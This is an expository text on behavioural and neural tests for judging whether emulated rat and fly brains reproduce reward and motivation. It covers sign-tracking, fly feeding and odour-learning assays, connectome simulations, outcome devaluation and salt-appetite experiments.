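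The model adjusts too slowly to some changes. Saunders and Robinson (2012) found, in *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, that injecting flupenthixol into the accumbens core of trained rats reduced sign-tracking but had essentially no effect on goal-tracking. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that real rats lost interest in the lever on the first trial after such an injection, whereas their simulated rats had to relearn its value first. The wanting account of dopamine predicts an immediate drop. The model has the same problem when a change in internal state, such as a sudden need for salt, immediately alters a cue's value.

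### The effect of waiting time

Lesaint and colleagues made a testable prediction about shortening the time between trials. Rats would have fewer chances to find the tray empty, so the tray would keep more of its value. The rats should then goal-track more, and the pellet should trigger less dopamine.

Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* by training seven rats with about 60 seconds between trials and 12 rats with about 120. The rats that waited longer spent more than twice as much time in the tray between trials and sign-tracked more. The pellet triggered dopamine release in this group but not reliably in the other, as the model predicted.

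The rats that Lee and colleagues shifted towards sign-tracking kept their dopamine response to the pellet, but the sign-trackers in the 2011 experiment lost theirs. The dopamine pattern therefore depends on the task's timing as well as the type of rat, so it can't serve as a fixed signature of sign-tracking in an emulation.

Researchers would be tempted to skip most of the waiting time, because the lever is out for only eight seconds in every minute and a half or so, and detailed brain simulations take a lot of computing power. Skipping it might turn an accurate emulation of a sign-tracker into a goal-tracker.

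Lee and colleagues also found that rats with the shorter wait typically put their heads in the tray for about two seconds when the lever appeared, and then went to the lever. An average over the eight seconds can hide this switch. An emulation could get the same index by visiting the two places in the opposite order, so researchers should also compare the sequence of movements.

### Other influences on the index

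Each rat's tendency is fairly stable. Meyer and colleagues report that the types stayed distinct over 22 days of training and that sign-tracking persisted after a six-week break. But the tendency takes a few sessions to appear. On the first day, most rats favour the tray, where they have already learned to find food.

The proportions of sign-trackers and goal-trackers vary between groups of rats. Of the 1,878 rats that Meyer and colleagues analysed, 35% were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers and 35% were intermediate. In *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior* (2013), Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared 557 rats of the same stock from two suppliers. Rats from one supplier tended to sign-track, while those from the other tended to goal-track. Even two colonies that a single supplier kept in the same town differed. Genes probably contribute, but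 the comparison could not separate their effects from those of early experience. Rats that suffer adversity early in life are more likely to become sign-trackers.

These proportions affect how much evidence a match provides. If an emulation's type were unrelated to its original's, and both came from a population like the one Meyer and colleagues studied, the two would still match about 34% of the time, and three out of three pairs would match about 4% of the time. Chance matches would be more common in a colony made up mostly of sign-trackers.

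An animal's category also depends on the cut-offs, and Meyer and colleagues call theirs "somewhat arbitrary". *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* used ±0.3 and excluded the rats in between. A rat that scores 0.52 and an emulation that scores 0.48 would fall into different categories under Meyer's rule but the same category under the ±0.3 rule. It makes more sense to compare the scores directly and judge the difference against how much the original rat's score varied from day to day.

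Uncertainty about whether food will follow the cue can also change how strongly the cue attracts an animal, so the emulation needs the same odds of food as the original had.

### Ruling out bad eyes and clumsy paws

The type of cue strongly affects whether animals sign-track or goal-track. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, trained some rats with a lever, which produces sign-tracking, and others with a click, which produces goal-tracking. A lever test could therefore mislead experimenters about an emulation, because a real lever makes a noise as it moves. An emulation with good hearing and poor eyesight might learn that the noise predicts food and wait at the tray, like a normal goal-tracker. Experimenters could check for this by silencing the simulated lever. If the emulation then stopped going to the tray when the lever appeared,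 it had been relying on the sound.

Clumsy paws are easier to detect. Researchers can measure how long the emulation stays near the lever, whether or not it manages to press it. Meyer and colleagues suggest using video to measure this for rewards, such as drugs, that make rats approach a lever without handling it much. Researchers could also let the emulation earn food by pressing the same lever. If it presses readily for food but ignores the lever when pressing earns nothing, clumsy paws don't explain why it ignores the lever.

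The interface can cause the opposite error. A rule that steers the simulated body towards any bright or moving object would make every emulation look like a sign-tracker. Presenting the lever and the food at unrelated times provides a control. Fifty-one living rats trained this way learned neither response, and an emulation trained this way should also ignore the lever.

Another test measures whether a rat will work to see the lever. After training, Flagel and colleagues gave the rats two holes to poke their noses into. Poking one made the lever appear for two seconds, without food, and poking the other did nothing. Both lines preferred the hole that produced the lever, but the sign-trackers' preference was stronger. The lever had become a reward in itself, and the rats showed this with a movement they had not used in training.

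This is a good check on an emulation that has trouble pressing levers, but not on one that cannot see them. It is less clear how closely the two measures should agree. In two sets of rats that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, the index accounted for about 40% of the variation in nose-poking for the lever. *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits* (2019) found that the index accounted for only about 15% of the variation in a more genetically varied stock. It used a score that combined nose pokes with lever contacts, because sign-trackers spend so much time handling the lever that they have less time to poke. An emulation could therefore match its original on the index but differ from it on this test, so researchers should record both scores from the living rat.

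### Before or after the scan

If a rat learns to sign-track before researchers scan its brain, its emulation should go to the lever the first time the lever appears. As with place preference, this would show that the scan had captured a learned value.

A rat that has never seen the lever dies without a score to compare with the emulation's. Using the bred lines avoids this problem. An untrained rat from the active line would almost certainly have become a sign-tracker, so its emulation should become one too.

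Researchers could also train an emulation of an ordinary rat many times from the same saved state, with small random differences in when the lever appeared. If it became a sign-tracker in nearly every run, the tendency was present in the modelled brain before training. If the runs split evenly between sign-tracking and goal-tracking, small differences in early experience would be enough to determine which one developed, so a mismatch between the rat and a single run of its emulation would be weak evidence of a fault.

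## Measuring reward in flies and in fly models built from connectomes

Most of the rodent tests have versions for flies, and researchers can already try some of these on models of the fly brain.

| Fly test | What experimenters record | Closest rodent test |
|---|---|---|
| Proboscis extension | Whether the fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar | Facial reactions to taste |
| Two-choice feeding | Sips from each of two foods | Sucrose preference and lick counts |
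| Light-triggered reward | Sips taken, or time spent, where light activates chosen neurons | Brain-stimulation reward |
| Odour-reward memory | Movement towards an odour that came with a reward | Conditioned place preference |
| Odour tracking without food | Running towards a food odour over repeated trials | Progressive ratio |
| Crossing an electric shock | Whether the fly crosses to reach food or a learned odour | Barrier in a maze |

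### Proboscis extension and sip counts

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used proboscis extension to check their brain model against living flies. They stuck each fly to a glass slide with nail polish, touched its proboscis with a taste solution three times and counted how many flies extended it at least once.

The strength of the solution affects what the test can detect. In one experiment, researchers used optogenetics to activate Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, by giving them a light-sensitive protein that makes them fire when a light comes on. Fewer flies then responded to weak sucrose, but the activation didn't fully suppress the response to a solution 20 times as strong. An emulation with a fault in these neurons might therefore pass a test that used only strong sugar. Three touches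 give only a very rough estimate of how readily a single fly responds, so comparing an emulation with its original would take many more touches.

Flies that can move freely can choose between foods. Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, put single flies in a chamber with two food probes, A and B, and counted their sips from each for 50 minutes. The score is

preference = (sips from A − sips from B) / total sips

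The preference index is a ratio, like a rat's sucrose preference, so it can stay the same even when appetite changes a lot. A fly that takes 300 sips from A and 100 from B scores 0.5, and so does an emulation that takes 30 and 10.

Christie and colleagues studied a pair of neurons called fox, in the region at the bottom of the fly brain that handles taste and feeding. A fly normally took more sips from a probe if light activated its sweet-sensing neurons each time it fed there. Silencing the fox neurons abolished this increase but did not reliably change the preference score.

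### Light in place of food

Flies also took more sips of plain agar jelly if feeding on it turned on a light that activated their fox neurons. This is the closest a fly comes to pressing a lever for brain stimulation. In another version, eight flies walked in a dark chamber for two minutes, and then red light pulsed on one side for three minutes. The flies gathered on the lit side if the light activated their fox neurons and avoided it if the light silenced those neurons.

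Both versions can mislead. Emory University (2024) describes overlapping circuits through which sweetness makes a fly stop walking, start eating, stay where it is and learn. A fly that stops whenever the light reaches it will spend more time on the lit side, even if the light isn't rewarding. When sips are counted instead, activating a neuron during a sip may produce another sip simply because the neuron triggers the feeding movement.

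Fdg neurons, which command feeding, show why this matters. When Christie and colleagues activated them, flies ate more and gathered on the lit side, much as they did with fox. But the flies did not learn to approach an odour paired with Fdg activation, although they did learn to approach one paired with fox activation.

### Remembering a rewarded odour

The memory test avoids both problems, because the light is off when the flies choose. Christie and colleagues trained groups of 12 to 14 flies with one minute of an odour with light, one minute of clean air, and one minute of a second odour without light. A minute later, they released the two odours into different quarters of the arena and measured where the flies went.

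With real sugar, this test depends on more than taste. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* reports that arabinose, which is sweet but has no food value for flies, produces a strong short-term memory, while sugars that are both sweet and nutritious also produce a long-term one. The nutrient signal acts quickly, since within two minutes of training flies prefer an odour paired with a nutritious sugar to one paired with a sugar that is only sweet. An emulated fly that can taste sugar but has no gut could therefore learn which odour came with sugar and fail to remember it the next day.

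Alcohol takes longer to become attractive. In 2011 Karla Kaun and colleagues introduced a test in which flies smell two odours, one paired with enough ethanol vapour to make them hyperactive. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* describes how the flies then have two minutes to climb a Y-shaped maze towards one odour or the other. Thirty minutes after training they avoid the odour paired with ethanol, but after 24 hours they prefer it. Doses too low to affect behaviour, or high enough to sedate the flies, don't produce the preference.

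An emulation would have to reproduce the reversal from aversion to preference as well as the final preference. In the software that Shiu and colleagues used, one second of brain activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so simulating the 24-hour wait alone would take about 300 days. Faster hardware would shorten this, but the wait can't be skipped, because whatever causes the reversal happens during it.

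### Running after an odour and crossing a shock

In *A Neural Circuit Arbitrates between Persistence and Withdrawal in Hungry Drosophila*, Sayin, De Backer and Siju (2019) measured persistence by putting single hungry flies on a treadmill and repeatedly presenting a food odour without ever giving them food. The flies kept tracking the odour and increased their effort from trial to trial. A rat on a progressive ratio schedule eventually slows down as food becomes harder to earn, so the two tests measure persistence under different conditions.

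Dopamine supports this persistence. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* reports that inactivating some dopamine neurons in two clusters strongly reduced odour tracking. A group of octopamine-releasing neurons linked to feeding counteracts the persistence. An accurate emulation of the fly should therefore track the odour more vigorously while it finds no food, and less once it eats.

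*Circuits that encode and guide alcohol-associated preference* reports that flies' memories of alcohol can last seven days and make them walk over a 120-volt electric shock when the associated odour is present. In Kaun's experiment, flies that had been exposed to only the odour or only the ethanol didn't show this reduced aversion to the shock, so the effect depended on learning to connect the two.

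In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) used food instead. Their flies had five minutes to cross a 75-volt zone and reach food that smelled of yeast. About 70% of the flies that had starved for 24 hours crossed, but few fed flies did. Starved flies also stayed back when there was no food to smell, so hunger probably had not simply numbed them to the shock.

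The team produced something like numbness in flies by silencing a small group of neurons that respond to shock. These flies approached the far end more readily whether hungry or fed, and with or without food. An emulation with missing shock sensors would do the same, so running the test without food would reveal the fault.

Silencing neurons that make leucokinin, a peptide involved in signalling hunger, had a more selective effect. Starved flies became less willing to cross, although they walked at normal speed, reacted normally to shock and could still find food when no shock was in the way. Their motivation was impaired while their senses and movement were intact. A connectome model is likely to have the same fault, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how peptides act on distant cells.

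### How hunger makes sugar more attractive

Hunger can change a fly's response to sugar before the signal leaves the sensory neurons. In 2012 Hidehiko Inagaki, David Anderson and colleagues found that starvation increases dopamine release onto the neurons that taste sugar. The dopamine strengthens these neurons' response, so a hungry fly reacts to weaker sugar solutions than a fed one. According to Shiu and colleagues, hunger also acts on a few neurons at the next stage of the pathway, and thirst adjusts the neurons that taste water.

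Hunger in flies acts partly in the Senses link of the chain from stimulus to behaviour, rather than wholly in the Value link, which makes motivational fidelity harder to separate from sensorimotor fidelity. If an emulated fly ignores weak sugar, its taste neurons may be too insensitive, or they may lack the dopamine that hunger should supply. Testing the emulation both fed and starved would help distinguish these faults. If its taste is dull but its hunger works, it should still respond to weaker sugar after a fast than before it.

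Modellers could produce the same change by making the sugar neurons fire faster whenever the program labels the fly as hungry, but the test would then check only how the rest of the brain responds to a stronger signal.

Hunger also acts deeper in the brain. *Drosophila mushroom bodies integrate hunger and satiety signals* (Tsao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) identified six types of dopamine neuron that control food-seeking through the mushroom body. Manipulating these neurons could stop hungry flies from looking for food or make fed flies look for it. Fed flies also forage naturally, and *Satiation state-dependent dopaminergic control of foraging in Drosophila* (Landayan, Feldman and Wolf, 2018) found that a different set of dopamine neurons drives this foraging. An emulation that forages at the right rate when starved could therefore have a fault that appears only after a meal.

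### Do flies "want" and "like"?

There is fairly good evidence that flies have something like wanting. Starved flies keep running after an odour that has brought them no reward, and they walk through an electric shock only when they smell food. In both tests, the fly's internal state makes a cue attractive, and the fly exerts effort or endures a shock to follow it.

Calling proboscis extension "liking" is harder to justify. Rats with almost no dopamine still react normally to sugar in the mouth, which is a large part of the case for separating liking from wanting. In flies, however, dopamine changes the reaction. It makes the sugar neurons more sensitive, and *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* describes a single dopamine neuron that controls the decision to extend the proboscis. The response may therefore measure how much the fly wants to eat as well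 as how it receives the taste.

Time spent feeding is another possible measure, though a long meal can also result from a weaker sweet signal. *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila* distinguishes eating out of need from eating for the properties of the food, and reports that longer feeding is a sign of the second. But *Dietary sugar inhibits satiation by decreasing the central processing of sweet taste* found that flies on a high-sugar diet had longer meals because their dopamine neurons responded less to sweetness.

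Christie and colleagues separated reward's effect on eating from its effect on learning. When they activated the fox neurons but blocked PAM neurons, a large group of reward-related dopamine neurons, the flies still ate more but no longer learned to approach the paired odour. This doesn't show that either effect corresponds to liking. Researchers comparing a fly with its emulation can record how readily each accepts sugar and how hard each works to reach it, without deciding what to call the fly's reaction to the taste.

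### A model tuned on sugar

Most current models start from the one that Shiu and colleagues published, which was also the brain in Eon's virtual fly. Each simulated neuron has a voltage, v, and a synaptic input, g, both in millivolts. With time in milliseconds, they follow

dv/dt = [g − (v + 52)] / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Without input, the voltage settles at −52 millivolts. If it passes −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike then changes g in every target neuron by

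W × number of synapses

The change is positive if the neuron that fired is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Solving these equations with W = 0.275 millivolts shows that a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections have far fewer synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many spikes arrive close together.

W was the only number the team adjusted. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, so this choice built in the model's basic response to sugar.

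The team then compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Many came from a screen in which they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 types, but a model that always predicted no response would have been right about 92, because only 14 types had any effect. Excluding this screen, 84% of the predictions agreed with experiments.

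This is still a good result for a model with one adjustable number. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the correct connection weights, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled them. The model also predicted that Ir94e neurons would suppress proboscis extension, and experiments confirmed this, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt.

None of this requires a working reward system. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) traced a path from taste neurons to the proboscis through just three layers of intermediate neurons. A model without a mushroom body could still use this path to extend its proboscis to sugar, much as a rat without a working forebrain still licks at sugar. The model also has no internal state.

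### Sugar, bitter and water in a second connectome

Minnick and colleagues kept the same settings but used the connectome of a different fly. In simulation, this fly's navigation depended heavily on a hand-written steering rule. They tested its taste pathways without simulating a body. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when they drove the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second, but did not fire at 100 spikes a second, the rate Shiu's team had used for tuning. In a rewired control, driving the sugar neurons had no effect at any stimulation rate.

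Bitter taste suppressed the response, as it does in living flies. Adding bitter input at 100 spikes a second reduced MN9's firing to 0.76 spikes a second, and input at 200 reduced it to 0.02. The team had recorded beforehand that they expected the model to fail this test, because most of the bitter neurons' shortest routes to MN9 are excitatory. Its success is therefore stronger evidence than a result the modellers were hoping for.

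Water alone had no effect on MN9, although a thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water and Shiu's original model also responds to it. Weaker connections could explain the difference. Shiu and colleagues had found that reducing W by 30% greatly weakened the response to water. The newer connectome appears to be missing many synapses, at least among the mushroom-body cells that represent odours, and missing synapses would have much the same effect as a lower W.

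Neither Minnick's fly model nor Shiu's includes thirst, so their different responses to water don't show that one fly is thirsty and the other isn't. A living fly's response to water depends on how dry it is, which means a model that always responds is no closer to the fly's motivation than one that never does. A useful test would compare a dry fly with one that has just drunk.

The sugar response is also fragile. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a little random input, averaging two spikes a second, MN9's response to sugar fell to 0.35 spikes a second and no longer met their criterion. Living brains are never completely silent, so testing the pathway in a silent network may make it look more reliable than it is.

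### Teaching a model to avoid an odour

Minnick and colleagues added learning at one type of synapse, from the mushroom body's odour cells (Kenyon cells) to its output neurons. In the compartments that handle aversive learning, a punishment signal weakened these synapses if the Kenyon cells had recently been active. All 20 simulated flies walked to an odour source before training, but none reached it after six training episodes. The "valence" v, which controls the steering rule, fell from 1.41 to −0.33.

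At first, the flies hadn't learned anything about the odour. They avoided it as thoroughly after punishment alone as after punishment paired with the odour, because most of this network's Kenyon cells keep firing without any odour. The team then cut one class of synapse in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, to 15% of its original strength. After that, all 20 flies still avoided the odour when it had been paired with punishment, but all 20 approached it after punishment alone.

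As in the navigation tests, counting the flies that reached the odour could hide a partial loss of attraction. At a low learning rate, training cut v to 0.44, but every fly still reached the odour.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added a similar rule to a model of the FlyWire brain. Each time punishment accompanied an odour, the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons that favour approach weakened by

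η × e × d × w₀

Here e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the average firing rate of 12 dopamine neurons that signal punishment, w₀ is the synapse's original strength and η is 0.000005. If a Kenyon cell fires 40 times a second and the dopamine neurons average 100, the synapse loses 2% of its original strength in one trial. Synapses also recover slightly after each update.

After 30 trials, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour had dropped from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. The overall change was 11.05 spikes a second, compared with 1.43 for an odour presented without punishment. Switching the rule off nearly eliminated the effect, and so did making each synapse follow a randomly chosen Kenyon cell. These figures come from five runs of one simulated brain, each with different random noise. The model could also learn a second odour, at 85.5% of the strength an untrained model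 reached, while keeping most of the first memory.

Under a different rule, dopamine that arrived before the odour strengthened the synapses, which let the model unlearn and relearn. In a simulated body, punishment after the odour cut the fly's walking speed from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2. Reversing the order restored nearly all of its speed in each of the four cycles.

Asis lists the parts that came from neither the connectome nor the original model. The antennal lobe had merged all odours into nearly the same signal, so Asis changed 44 of its neurons from excitatory to inhibitory. Too few Kenyon cells then responded, so Asis made the Kenyon cells' input connections eight times as strong. The model has no sensors for pain, so the program activated the punishment neurons directly. After these changes, the flies' wiring determined which odours the model could tell apart. But the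 direction of the change was largely built in, because punishment acted only on connections to the approach neurons.

Asis dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, a routine simplification. Restoring these connections made the learned changes two to three times as large and engaged the output neurons that favour avoidance, which had barely responded before.

### From sugar to the reward neurons

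Asis could not test reward learning because none of the model's 307 PAM neurons fired. Sugar should activate these neurons, whose dopamine teaches the fly that an odour predicts food.

The pathway works in living flies. Christie and colleagues activated fox neurons in dissected fly brains and saw PAM neurons respond in four parts of the mushroom body. In whole flies, silencing either fox or one type of neuron between fox and the PAM neurons weakened the learning that sweet-sensing neurons normally produce. The model's silence is therefore a fault in the model or its settings.

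Christie and colleagues had already gotten the signal to reach PAM neurons in a simulation based on the same model. They raised W from 0.275 to between 0.37 and 0.39 millivolts, and stimulated sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the brain along with other neurons further along the taste pathway. At the highest weight and high input rates, about 200 PAM neurons responded, according to Asis. Silencing fox nearly eliminated the response.

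Asis repeated this protocol and found at most 17 responding PAM neurons. Silencing fox didn't reduce the number, so those few responses probably came from bursts of activity across the whole brain. Asis suggests that the two simulations may have differed in a setting that Christie and colleagues didn't specify, such as the smallest connection they included. But including every connection didn't restore the response in Asis's simulation, so the cause remains unknown.

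Two features of the original simulation make the disagreement less surprising. Shiu and colleagues had checked their model's predictions with W up to 30% above its normal value, or about 0.36. Christie and colleagues used only higher weights, at which nobody had checked the feeding predictions as a whole. They also counted a neuron as responding if it fired at all during the simulated trials, so the count doesn't measure how strong the dopamine signal was.

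The experiments on living flies are much better evidence for the pathway than either simulation. But an emulation has to carry the sugar signal to the reward neurons. If W must be higher for the signal to reach those neurons than to move the proboscis, modellers may need different strengths for different connections. They should set these strengths from recordings of neural activity before testing whether the model learns from sugar.

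### Which tests current models can take

| Fly test | Current models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proboscis extension to sugar | Pass | Modellers tuned the response |
| Suppression by bitter taste | Pass | Tests a feeding reflex |
| Proboscis extension to water | Mixed results | No thirst |
| Greater sugar sensitivity when hungry | Fail | No hunger, and no dopamine effect on taste neurons |
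| Learned odour avoidance | Pass with an added rule | Modellers supply the punishment signal |
| Learned approach to an odour paired with sugar | No reliable test yet | Sugar doesn't dependably activate reward neurons |
| Light-triggered reward | Immediate reactions only | Choosing to return requires reward learning |
| Sips over a whole meal | No meaningful test yet | No gut signals to end the meal |
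| Persistence without food | No meaningful test yet | No hunger, and eating can't stop the search |
| Crossing a shock for food | No meaningful test yet | No shock sensors or hunger peptides |

Minnick's simulated fly could walk on a virtual treadmill today, and it might look very persistent because its attraction to odours hardly changes. But it couldn't increase its effort after a failure or stop after a meal, and those changes in behaviour would distinguish a hungry fly from a program that always walks towards odours.

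Odour-sugar memory is probably the most useful test to attempt next. Modellers could start by activating the PAM neurons directly, as Asis did with the punishment neurons, to find out whether the mushroom body can learn to approach an odour. They could then replace that artificial signal with simulated sugar on the fly's tongue. If the fly learned only in the first version, the fault would lie between the tongue and the dopamine neurons. If it failed in both, modellers would need to check the learning rule, the mushroom body and the steering before the taste pathway.

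## Changing hunger, salt need and dopamine while the movement stays the same

The best way to tell a lack of motivation from a motor fault is to change only the reward's value to the animal and keep the cue, movement and body the same. If behaviour then changes, the cause can't be the legs or eyes, which are unchanged. A good emulation's behaviour should change as the original's would. Experimenters can alter the reward's value by feeding the animal, making it need salt or giving it drugs that act on its reward circuits.

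### Two levers and two foods

Psychologists call the feeding version outcome devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trace it to a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and the experimenters then paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill. In a later test where the lever delivered nothing, these rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not been paired with the pellets.

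Many laboratories now use two foods and let the animal eat its fill of one, instead of pairing a food with illness. In *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats*, the foods were chocolate pellets and sweetened condensed milk, each earned by pressing a different lever. The rats ate as much as they liked of one food for an hour, then had access to both levers for five minutes without rewards. Two days later they repeated the test with the other food. Because the levers deliver no food during the test, a rat can't learn from pressing one that its food has become less appealing. It has to combine its memory of which food each lever delivered with how much it wants each food now.

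The second lever controls for general slowing. A rat that has just eaten may be sleepy, so a fall in pressing on a single lever is weak evidence that it values the food less. In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, rats that had filled up on both foods pressed much less overall. When only one food is devalued, a sleepy or slow animal should press both levers less, but only an animal that knows which food it no longer wants should avoid just one of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

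| Presses in five minutes, after a meal of pellets | Pellet lever | Milk lever | Share on milk lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rat | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Emulation with slow paws | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Emulation that ignores the meal | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The emulation that ignores the meal makes the same number of presses as the rat, so comparing totals would miss its fault. The slow emulation makes half as many presses but values the foods correctly. Repeating the test after a meal of milk helps rule out a bias towards one lever.

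An emulation that can't taste the difference between pellets and milk would also press both levers equally often. Experimenters can check for this by offering both foods free after the test. The rats in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* passed this check, eating less of the food they had already filled up on. One group had eaten 9.9 grams before the test and the other 5.5, yet both clearly preferred the lever for the food they hadn't just eaten, so the emulation may not have to eat exactly as much as the original animal did.

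### Why a normal rat can fail

Rats with a normal appetite sometimes keep pressing for a food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that long training creates a habit, so the sight of the lever triggers the press without any thought of the food. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017), rats ate either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow before a three-minute test. The choice of meal affected pressing in rats with eight days of training, but not in rats with two or 16 days. An emulation that ignored the meal could therefore be a faithful copy of a rat with a habit, and the comparison is fair only if the emulation and the rat have had the same training.

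Adding rewards later in the session helps locate a fault. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes five minutes without rewards followed by 25 minutes with them. If an emulation that has eaten a meal slows down only once the unwanted pellets arrive, its response to the food is probably sound, and the fault lies in how it uses the food's value to choose an action.

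Rats may also need to taste a food in their new state before they change how hard they work for it, a requirement that Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe hungry rats that learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. An emulation that worked harder for the solution without that experience would be a less accurate copy of a rat.

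The hour of eating in a devaluation test provides this experience because the rat is still tasting the food as it fills up. Illness doesn't provide it, because it comes after the meal. Even so, some responses change after illness without any further tasting. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse for half of them. After a single session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected first made the second response, the one closest to the sugar, less often than the others, but made the first response just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first response and left the second unchanged.

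This may explain why Robert Rescorla found that rats changed their lever pressing without tasting the food again. His rats didn't have to push open a flap to reach the food, so there was one less step between pressing the lever and getting the reward. An emulation could pass or fail depending on how the simulated food tray is arranged.

### The salt experiment

Hunger is a weak test of whether an animal can work out a new value, because every laboratory rat has eaten while hungry and while full. Salt need is a better test, because few rats in laboratories have ever been short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used it to test 12 female rats with tubes leading into their mouths.

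The rats learned about three levers, each with its own role:

- One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a salt solution three times as strong as seawater squirted into the rat's mouth.
- Another came out elsewhere with a different sound and predicted sugar solution.
- The third predicted nothing.

Pressing a lever had no effect on what followed. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

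One night the team injected the rats with a hormone that increases salt appetite and with furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete salt. The next day the levers appeared, but no solution was delivered. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

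A general rise in activity can't explain the result, because the rats' interest in the sugar lever didn't change and they went on ignoring the third lever. Poor movement or eyesight can't explain it either, since the same rats had seen the same lever two days earlier and backed away. Previous experience with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be attractive, as Robinson and Berridge acknowledge, but it doesn't explain why the new attraction was limited to the salt lever.

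Liking changed as well. Most of the rats made positive facial reactions towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt. When the team later gave them the solution, they made 40 times as many positive reactions as before and fewer than half as many aversive ones. Several days later, once the rats had replenished their salt, the lever became partly repulsive again, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

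Sign-trackers and goal-trackers approached the salt lever equally. An emulated goal-tracker that stayed away from it would therefore be faulty, even though real goal-trackers usually show little interest in a lever that predicts food pellets.

Another version of the test needs almost no body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that learned the same lesson from tones, which they couldn't approach or gnaw. Neurons in the ventral pallidum fired at the sugar tone but not at the salt tone. Once the rats needed salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, here too before the rats had tasted salt again. Researchers could look for this change in an emulation with its simulated legs switched off.

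The test depends on the rat never having needed salt before, so the living animal can take it only once. If it takes the test before its brain is scanned, the emulation will inherit that experience. It would be better to scan a trained rat before its first salt depletion and compare the emulation with other rats that had the same training. Nearly every rat in the experiment changed in the same direction, so a group provides a fairly good standard.

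### Why stored values are not enough

Suppose an animal stores only one number for the salt lever, V, and learns as in the model of the sucrose preference test, so that each squirt of salt moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward r. The reward is −1 while salt is disgusting, so after many pairings V is close to −1. Losing salt doesn't change V, because the learning rule doesn't include the state of the body. The animal therefore still backs away from the lever on the test day. If the experimenters let it taste the salt, r becomes +1, but V doesn't rise above zero until the seventh taste. The real rats changed their behaviour before they had tasted any salt in the depleted state.

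Zhang and colleagues add a factor, κ (kappa), for the current state of the body and brain. A cue's pull on the animal is then one of these:

pull = κ × r + γV(s′)

pull = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the reward the cue signals, and the last term covers any later rewards, discounted by γ. When the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and both formulas give the ordinary learned value. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt doesn't have to change how strongly a sugar cue attracts the animal.

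The first formula, which multiplies by κ, suits changes in strength, as when hunger makes a food cue more attractive. It can't turn disgust into desire, because κ is always positive. If a salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 with nothing to follow, and κ rises to 5, the first formula gives −6.5, which would make the rat more frightened of the lever. The second gives −1.3 + 1.6, or about +0.3, and the rat approaches. Allowing κ to be negative in the first formula would also reverse the sign, but then the most disgusting of several salt solutions would become the most attractive, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

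### The reply from model-based learning

The κ formula describes the change in the rats but doesn't explain how a brain produces it. Peter Dayan and Berridge himself make this criticism of the earlier model in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). They argue that the lever must call up what is coming (a salty taste) as well as how good or bad it was. Otherwise, the brain couldn't know that a need for salt should affect this lever but not the sugar lever. They therefore call the process model-based.

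An ordinary model-based planner would also fail if it looked up how good each outcome had been in the past, because every memory of strong salt was bad. The brain has to work out the value of saltiness from its present state. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody had yet written a complete algorithm for this.

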